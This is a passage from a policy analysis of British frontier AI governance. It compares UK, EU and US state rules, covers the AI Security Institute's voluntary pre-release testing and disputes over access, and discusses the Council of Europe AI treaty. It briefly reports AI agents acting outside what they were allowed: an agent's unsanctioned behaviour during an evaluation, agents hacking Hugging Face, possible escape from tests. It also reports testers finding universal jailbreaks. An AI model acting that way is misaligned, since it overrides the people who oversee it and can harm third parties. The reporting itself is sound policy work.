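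Both are opinion pieces by people who wanted a different clause, and the minister could not readily give an example, so the matter remains unsettled. Smith's argument that developers could be covered as critical suppliers is at least plausible. As more essential services come to depend on a few models, a regulator could reasonably decide that the failure of one of them would be as serious as the failure of the pathology supplier. If she is also right about the testing power, ministers could impose part of a frontier bill through regulations. But no developer would have to test anything until ministers or a regulator acted, and an unreleased model would not be supplying an essential service.

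The government rejected a power to shut AI systems down. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a "kill switch". According to Mondaq (2026), the amendments would have let a minister order the closure of data centres or AI systems as a last resort, when they threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The power could still have shut down a model running in a British data centre, though not one running abroad.

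The bill would still let ministers direct regulated organisations to act against imminent threats to national security. They could presumably tell an electricity company to disconnect an AI system from its network. That would protect one company, but the developer could keep selling the same system to everyone else.

### Europe and the American states

Other lawmakers have already answered several questions that Britain left open, including which companies to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds will eventually cover models that are no longer at the frontier, but the problem is manageable because the European Commission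 can revise the EU's figure.

The EU's duties on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, much as Kyle proposed for Britain in February 2024. It must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to do this. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it.

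The United States has no federal frontier AI statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. California's law came into force on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but appears to go further by requiring outside audits.

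| | UK (December 2026) | EU AI Act (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | California SB 53 (in force 1 January 2026) | New York RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety framework** | No duty | No direct duty to publish; signatories of the code give the Commission a framework and publish a summary where needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
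| **Testing** | No duty | Developer must evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | No set tests; developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| **Incident reporting** | No general duty on developers; cyber bill would cover essential services and their IT | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes, to the state |
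| **Outside audit** | No duty for model safety | No routine audit; Commission can appoint experts to examine a model | No | No | Yes |
| **Power to stop or fine** | Fines and orders under other laws; none for a dangerous capability | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; Commission can restrict or recall a model | Fines up to $1 million per violation; no power to stop a release | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations; no power to stop a release | Fines; no power to stop a release |

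Only the EU can take a model off the market because of the risk it poses. Even there, a developer does not need a licence to release a model. The Commission acts after release, and it has had this power for only a few months. New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025, in a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the prohibition was dropped in negotiations with the governor, Kathy Hochul.

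A $1 million fine is small for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, so the American state laws probably depend more on the embarrassment of a public enforcement case. But unlike a voluntary agreement, they can be enforced in court. In California, for example, the attorney general can sue a developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it.

In the pathogen example, EU law would require the developer to assess and reduce the risk, and the Commission could restrict the model if the developer did too little. In California, the developer would have to publish a summary of its assessment when it released the model, but could leave out details that endangered public safety. In Britain, it could release the model without telling the government anything.

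British users get some protection from these foreign laws. A company that makes its model safer to comply with EU law will often sell the same version in Britain, and anyone in Britain can read a framework published in California. London-based Google DeepMind is part of a company that owes the European Commission safety duties for models sold in the EU but owes the British government no equivalent duties. Incident reports go to EU and Californian officials, who have no general obligation to share them with Britain, and California exempts the reports from its public records law. If a foreign regulator decides that a risk is acceptable, the British government has no legal power of its own to act on a different view.

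The usual objection to copying the EU is that companies would release their models later in Britain, or not at all. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures do not isolate the effect of the AI Act, because the EU also has strict data protection and competition law, and some of the delays may have had commercial causes. But they suggest that Britain, without a frontier AI law, already has more than half the EU's rate of delayed or withheld releases.

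## What do the voluntary agreements with developers deliver?

No British law makes a developer show an unreleased model to the government, so AISI sees one only when the developer agrees. Developers have made general promises at two summits, and three of them have signed memoranda with ministers. AISI has built working relationships with most of the large Western companies and tested many of their best models before release. But it has received some models late, or in a form that later changed. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two companies to withhold their newest models from AISI temporarily.

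### The promises on paper

At Bletchley in 2023 the companies agreed in general terms that governments should help to test new models. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made more specific promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, or levels of severe risk that the company would not accept without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

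On paper this goes further than Labour's short bill, which apparently would not have blocked a model's release. But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite its framework later. The commitments are expressly voluntary, with no penalty, no body to rule on complaints and no procedure for leaving, so a company that changed its mind would mainly risk embarrassment.

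The Seoul commitments also gave AISI no right to test anything. The companies promised only to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, including those by their home governments. For most of the important developers, that means the United States. The companies could leave out of their public reports anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They were still supposed to share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

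The British government's memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025) are at least as much about growth as about safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the Anthropic memorandum as an agreement on "AI opportunities" that would help the economy. The OpenAI memorandum covers data centres, public services and more sharing of technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind agreed to open an automated science laboratory in Britain and do safety research with AISI. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do, and neither can sue the other for failing to do it.

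AISI was testing models about a year before ministers signed the first of these documents, so the documents can't be how it got access. That access seems to rest mostly on AISI's working relationship with the companies. The companies get free tests from people who know a lot about weapons and hacking, and they can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined their models. A company that no longer thought this worthwhile could end the arrangement by not sending its next model.

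### What AISI has seen

Developers have sometimes given the AI Security Institute (AISI) extensive access. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with it on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, mainly to stop people using them to make biological weapons. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI shared unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal guidance on its safety work and test models with the guardrails removed. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development. A tester who sees only the public version of a model can measure how often it refuses dangerous requests, but not how much help it could give if someone got past the refusals. AISI said it had needed this depth of access to do the work.

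By the end of 2025 AISI had two years of results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that models had succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. Companies also publish their own test results, but each chooses its own tests, which makes the results hard for a government to compare.

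In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared people would use it to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Ministers used them almost at once in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that models were becoming able to find flaws in software, and write the code to exploit them, at a speed that had been impossible a year earlier.

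AISI also advises the prime minister. In November 2026 it told Andy Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. A government without its own testers would have had to rely for that judgement on the companies, or on private groups that depend on the companies for access.

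According to IBTimes UK, Narayan repeated in August 2026 that only the United States has comparable access. The case of Mythos supports this claim, as does a minister's statement in May, recorded by Westminster Brief, that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. These are mostly the government's claims about its own institute, and they concern access in practice. AISI does not have the European Commission's legal powers over models.

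American officials also test models by agreement. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But if an American company refuses, the US government can put much more pressure on it than Britain can.

### Late and partial access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a detailed account of its safety tests. It published a short account about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, but told Time magazine that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it.

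The parliamentarians had a point, because a safety report published a month after the model is of limited use and the Seoul commitments were meant to make companies more open. But the companies had accepted no deadline for publishing results and no duty to let AISI test first, so the parliamentarians could argue little more than that the spirit of the commitments had been broken.

OpenAI let AISI test GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026, but changed the safeguards afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testing had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks. AISI was unable to run the tests needed to check this. OpenAI then offered a version of the model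 to the general public, although AISI had found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

In the Transformer piece, Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked. He did not say the model was dangerous, and he accepted that the safeguards might work and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. His objection is fair and would apply to any developer that changed its safeguards after AISI had finished testing.

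AISI cannot hold back a release, so its findings matter only if the company acts on them. Executives told MPs in October 2026 that their companies would. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that his company would investigate a warning from AISI immediately and could halt the training or release of a model it controlled. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that his company would withdraw a model if it received convincing evidence of danger. Anthropic would presumably judge for itself whether the evidence was convincing. Both men said that their companies do not always control models that other firms host.

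Duff Gordon gave a good example of restraint. OpenAI had just scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, he said, "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have released it. But he presented this as OpenAI's own decision, and it doesn't show what the company would do if AISI objected to a model that OpenAI thought was safe.

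### The redacted report

A developer can also give outsiders access and still withhold some of what they learn from the public. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, to examine internal data and interview staff about how quickly it was developing its models. METR published its report on 5 November, with many passages removed at Anthropic's request. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

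Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text of METR's report. The company refused a week later. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had already argued that publishing it would worsen the risks that worried METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He and White both accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

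Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His logic is sound, since a roadmap for competitors does no harm if they never see it. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a committee of MPs could keep such a document safe, but it has little reason to doubt that AISI could, since AISI already handles unreleased models. Commons committees can order people to produce documents, but they have little practical means of punishing a company that refuses, especially one based abroad.

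Anthropic does not seem to have broken any promise here. The Seoul commitments allow companies to protect commercial secrets, and nothing obliged Anthropic to invite METR. If it had not, Byrne would have had no report to ask for. A company that expects each disclosure to bring demands for more might decide to disclose less, and voluntary oversight offers no good way to prevent that.

MPs have had trouble getting information from the British side too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that the institute had left a request to meet his committee unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. This may just have been bad administration. Three days before the meeting, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Narayan the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance*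 (2026). She asked which reporting requirements applied after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

### Washington's say

In 2026 the US government twice restricted what American developers could share with people abroad. It first blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national. The Lords were discussing the order by 16 June, and a minister told them that AISI had received both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to a summary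 in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) says Anthropic declined to submit the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, put it more gently in a letter to Byrne, saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

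An explanation emerged in late September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

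Security is a plausible motive, because a model that is very good at hacking could do damage if it leaked or escaped from a test. The AI Security Institute had reason to take this risk seriously. It published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and on 1 October it described changes to its own security and the work that remained. British officials also told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, which is compatible with the security explanation.

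*Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico story, explains that the request left the companies to choose between refusing AISI and annoying the White House. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as soon as possible.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House changed its mind after Narayan lobbied it. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers had talked to technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

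The interruption therefore lasted about six weeks, if it began with Mythos 5.1, and it was never complete. AISI published its findings on Astra on 28 September, in the middle of the dispute. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI may not have got back everything it had missed. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

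When a reporter asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan answered that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about that. None of the reports mentions a written guarantee. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that access to frontier models is increasingly decided as a matter of national security, by a few people and on terms nobody else can see. In July, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that the longer-term answer was to buy enough of the technology Britain needs, from more suppliers, and to build some of it at home. That might give Britain more bargaining power in several years, but it would not have got AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1 in September.

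### What a law would have changed

Voluntary access came sooner than a statute could have provided it. AISI had begun testing before Labour took office in July 2024. If ministers had introduced a bill that month, and Parliament had taken as long over it as over the Crime and Policing Act, companies would have had no legal duty until the autumn of 2025. By then OpenAI had given AISI unguarded versions of its models. This supports starting with voluntary agreements, but Parliament could have added a law later while AISI kept testing. In late November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street, Burnham was still only asking companies to be transparent.

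Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew the opposite conclusion from the Mythos 5.1 episode and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. In a post quoted by The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The Commons business committee considered mandatory independent testing in October, as LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* had said it would.

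A legal duty to submit models before release would probably have prevented the delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Google would have had little reason to break a clear British law to save a few weeks. It would not have solved the problem with GPT-5.5, because AISI had already tested that model. For that, Parliament would have had to require companies to submit the final version, including its safeguards, and to give AISI enough time to test it again. Companies would object to the delay with some justification, since they often adjust safeguards right up to release and afterwards.

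The short bill would not have helped Byrne either, because it would have given a right to test finished models, and the redacted report was about how fast Anthropic was doing research. The government would have needed a power to demand documents, like those British regulators already use on banks and broadcasters. Even then, a regulator or AISI would probably have received the missing pages, and MPs would have had to rely on its summary.

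A British statute would have been least effective against the White House. When the US government formally restricted Anthropic's models in June, a British duty to hand them over would have forced the company to break either British or US law, and it would surely have obeyed its own government. The September request was apparently less formal, so a statute might have helped a little by letting Anthropic tell the White House that British law left it no choice. But the White House could then have turned the request into an order, having shown in June that it was willing to do so.

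Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not released it in Britain. A hacker with access to such a model in another country could still use it against a British hospital. Parliament could try to cover every model trained by a company that does business in Britain. The British government would then be ordering American companies to hand over models that the US government wanted them to keep back, and it would still have to persuade Washington to allow the handover.

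## What has Britain signed internationally, and does any of it bind?

Britain has signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, but has not ratified it, and the treaty was not in force in December 2026. A state that ratifies it can comply without a frontier AI law, because each government decides how to deal with private companies. The declarations Britain has signed at AI summits create no legal duties, and it declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025.

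### What a signature commits Britain to

Britain signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, signed it in Vilnius, seven weeks after Labour's first King's Speech. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including Britain, and is separate from the EU. The Law Gazette called the signing the government's first step towards regulating AI.

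Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state ratifies or makes clear that it will not join. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), describes this as less than being fully bound but more than a political gesture. Britain might breach this duty by abolishing people's right to challenge decisions that public bodies make with AI. Failing to pass a frontier bill does not breach it, because Article 18 only requires a state to refrain from certain acts.

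To ratify the treaty, ministers must lay it before Parliament with an explanatory memorandum, under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Both Houses then have 21 sitting days to object. If neither does, ministers can ratify without a vote. They can override an objection from the Lords by explaining why. An objection from the Commons blocks ratification for another 21 sitting days, and MPs can object repeatedly. The process would take a government with a majority a couple of months, but only ministers can start it.

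Governments normally bring British law into line with a treaty before they ratify it, but ministers can set a date for ratification while that work is still going on. In October 2026, for example, Lord Wood told the Lords that he expected Britain to ratify another Council of Europe treaty, on compensation claims for Ukraine, in spring 2027, subject to domestic implementation and scrutiny under the 2010 Act (UK Parliament, *International Claims Commission*, 2026).

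Britain has also been slow to ratify a convention protecting lawyers, which it was among the first to sign in May 2025. An MP was still asking about the delay in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Council of Europe Convention for the Protection of the Profession of Lawyer* (2026). The AI treaty's two years without ratification therefore don't prove that ministers have turned against it.

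### One ratification out of five

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. In June 2026 the Council of Europe named the EU as the only party. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and a single ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

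The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from states that are. Fifteen of the signatories qualify, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

The EU could move first because it already had the AI Act to carry out most of what the treaty requires. The European Parliament approved ratification on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). Other signatories would have to check their laws against the treaty or prepare new ones.

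Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work Portfolio summarises, calls the treaty "expressive hard law". It has the form of binding law, but until it takes effect it mainly lets governments show what they support. They get credit for signing without having to change much at home. Portfolio also suggests that some governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, a body of member governments that would interpret the treaty and monitor how states apply it. The conference could make recommendations but could not fine anyone. Each state would have to report to it within two years of joining, and Britain's report would have to explain what the government was doing about private AI companies.

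### What the treaty requires

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) sets out general principles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. For most of them, each state must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that "maintain" is there so that existing laws can count. The treaty is meant to ensure that states apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones.

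The treaty's rules on risk come closest to a frontier bill. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must continue throughout a system's life and include written records. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use and again after significant changes. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI they think are incompatible with human rights. The requirement to test before first use sounds much like the one in the short bill described in the press, but each state decides when testing is appropriate and who does it.

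The rules on remedies are mostly for people affected by a decision. If a council used AI to help decide that someone should lose a benefit, that person should be able to get enough information to contest it and have somewhere to complain. States must also give one or more independent bodies the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. Britain could probably name several existing regulators for this role.

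Public authorities and companies acting on their behalf have to follow all of this. For other companies, the treaty only requires states to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A state must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. Britain had no declaration on the Dutch list, so it would have to choose by the time it ratified, though it could change that choice later.

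The second option is very flexible. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the duty to address risks from private actors is binding but does not necessarily require legislation, and states may use "administrative and voluntary measures". The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but governments negotiated it alongside the treaty, so a state that relied on voluntary agreements would have a good case that it had complied.

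Earlier drafts were stricter. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the drafts of 2022 and early 2023 applied to AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. They also gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of decisions. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of those rights. The negotiations were confidential, so outsiders can't tell which governments wanted the change, although campaigners blamed the United States. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. It regretted that the final draft did not cover them "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

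Stoyanova does not think general wording necessarily makes obligations weak. She reads the treaty as still requiring states to protect people from harm by companies, much as the European Convention on Human Rights does. She also finds the two options for private companies hard to tell apart. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret that convention, including some that the state in question has not ratified, so the AI treaty might eventually influence a judgment against Britain. But a court case normally comes after somebody has been harmed, and a frontier bill would be meant to apply earlier.

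### How much of it would reach a frontier developer?

The treaty has no separate category for frontier models and sets no threshold of computing power or capability. Its definition of AI covers both a tool that sorts job applications and the most powerful model in the world. States are supposed to match their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm, which might justify stricter rules for frontier developers, but the treaty doesn't prescribe any.

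Suppose again that a company finds its unreleased model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The treaty exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. A laboratory study of the information the model can give about viruses would probably be exempt. The exemption probably wouldn't cover a test in which an AI agent escaped and read a hospital's patient records, because that would invade patients' privacy.

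The exemption would end once the company released the model. According to the explanatory report, the system's design and development would in principle have to comply too. Britain would then have to address the risk, at least if it accepted that helping someone make a pathogen threatens the right to life. It could point to AISI's testing, the companies' voluntary commitments and the work of existing regulators. Somebody might argue that these measures were inadequate, but the treaty has no court to decide. States have to resolve disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any state can leave at about three months' notice.

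National defence is outside the treaty, and states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. The second exemption depends on what an AI system is used for, not who built it. If an intelligence agency and a bank used the same model, the treaty would still cover the bank's use. AISI's tests for weapons and hacking risks might well count as protecting national security, in which case the treaty would put little pressure on Britain to improve them.

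The treaty's effect on a frontier developer therefore depends almost entirely on domestic law. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so ratification added little to developers' existing duties there. If Britain ratified and relied on its current arrangements, Google DeepMind's duties under British law would not change.

Some British laws might still need to change, mainly to protect people affected by automated decisions. Louise Hooper, a barrister who has advised the Council of Europe, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that Britain would probably need to amend some legislation to make private companies respect human rights when they use AI (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). She found gaps in product safety law and in contracts between businesses. She also wanted a legal basis for the standard under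 which government departments publish details of the algorithms they use, because departments were not following it properly. None of these changes would be a law on dangerous frontier models.

### The government's answer on ratification

In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law urged the British government to speed up ratification and to pass flexible AI rules covering the public and private sectors. In February 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked in the Lords when Britain would ratify (Hansard, *AI superintelligence*, 2026). He asked again on 23 June, reminding the minister, Baroness Lloyd, that the government had said "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once Britain ratified.

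She gave no date. According to Westminster Brief, she replied that the treaty was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left states broad discretion over how to apply it, including through sector-led regulation. In March she had written that Britain already complied with its human rights obligations, and had cited its signature of the treaty as a sign of its international role, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026).

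Baroness Lloyd's account of the treaty is accurate, but it makes the delay in ratifying it harder to understand. If Britain's existing approach is enough, ratifying would require little of the government. If Britain has to improve its laws first, as the government's earlier statement implied, ministers could say which ones. They may have given the work a low priority. They may also be reluctant to make the declaration on private companies, which would require them to state formally whether they intend to rely on voluntary measures.

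On 17 November 2026 ten people, most of them from human rights and technology organisations, wrote to Andy Burnham to ask for a human rights-based AI bill. They wanted it to put mandatory duties on everyone from developers to users, ban some kinds of AI, create an independent regulator, ratify the treaty and allow no exemptions that would weaken people's rights. That goes well beyond the treaty, which has exemptions for national security, defence and research, so Burnham could ratify it and still turn down most of what they asked for.

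The signatories also complained that the government was late in replying to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In September, the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called for an AI bill and a new regulator, and had criticised the law for failing to target the companies that create AI systems. In its reply, the government did not commit to a bill or a statutory oversight body and promised only to keep the current framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

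### Paris and New Delhi

Britain's record on summit declarations is less consistent. The Conservative government signed the declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The Labour government did not sign the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, and neither did the United States. Around 60 countries signed it, including France, China and India.

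The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the refusal to sign could damage the country's credibility on safe AI.

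Britain's criticism of the Paris statement was reasonable. The statement contained much less about dangerous capabilities than the Bletchley Declaration, and a government concerned about those might not want to sign a weaker text. Britain had signed the Framework Convention only five months earlier, even though the convention exempts national security, but the two decisions are compatible. The exemption leaves the government free to act on security as it likes, whereas Britain objected to the Paris statement because it didn't address threats enough.

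The government's explanation fits the next summit less well. In February 2026 Narayan went to New Delhi, where Britain endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, which relied on voluntary initiatives. It contained no concrete safety commitments, so a lack of practical clarity evidently did not always stop Britain from signing. This time the United States also signed, as did China.

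Britain made the same choice as the United States on all four summit declarations and on the Framework Convention. This is limited evidence of American influence, because most of the governments at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi also signed. Paris was the only summit where the two countries refused to sign while most others did, and Britain had a plausible reason of its own. But the refusal came in the same month as the first reports that ministers had delayed the frontier bill to avoid upsetting Donald Trump, which makes it harder to believe that the United States had no influence on the decision.

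## How could the lack of a domestic law weaken a treaty drafter?

When people say that Britain lacks credibility on AI rules, they can mean several things. Other governments may doubt that British ministers want binding rules, or resent being asked to do what Britain has not done. They may expect Britain to sign an agreement but not carry it out. They may think its draft would contain clauses that Britain has never tried to enforce, or expect few consequences from rejecting it. Britain could fix any one of these problems and still have the others. Doubts about sincerity and delivery are probably the most damaging, while Britain's lack of leverage has little to do with the missing law.

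### A law as a costly signal

Any government can claim to favour strict rules on frontier developers, even one that hopes the negotiations will fail. The claim is more believable if the government also does something that an insincere government would be unlikely to do. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to do this. They can tie their hands, by making sure that domestic audiences will punish them if they go back on their word, or they can sink costs, by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops.

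Passing a frontier AI law would take up parliamentary time and cause a quarrel with American companies and perhaps the White House. It would also bind later ministers, who would have to ask Parliament publicly to repeal any duties they disliked. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that mobilisation has a similar double effect, because it costs money whatever happens and also makes victory more likely if war comes. In the same way, a government that already has a frontier law would find a treaty easier to carry out. Slantchev's paper is about military crises, so this is only an analogy, but the basic logic of costly signals should apply to legislation too.

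Slantchev also finds that bluffing is possible when one act both sinks costs and ties hands, so a law would not prove that Britain was sincere. The short bill described in the press would have been a fairly weak signal, because it required so little of companies that an uncommitted government might have passed it for show. But its absence suggests a lack of commitment more strongly than the absence of an ambitious law would, because a government that won't accept a small burden for a policy probably doesn't want it very much.

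Labour's manifesto pledge should have constrained ministers to some extent, because they made it publicly to voters. In practice they delayed the bill and suffered little political damage. Foreign officials might conclude that a British prime minister could break an international promise on frontier AI with as little damage, at least at home.

### What a missing bill does to belief

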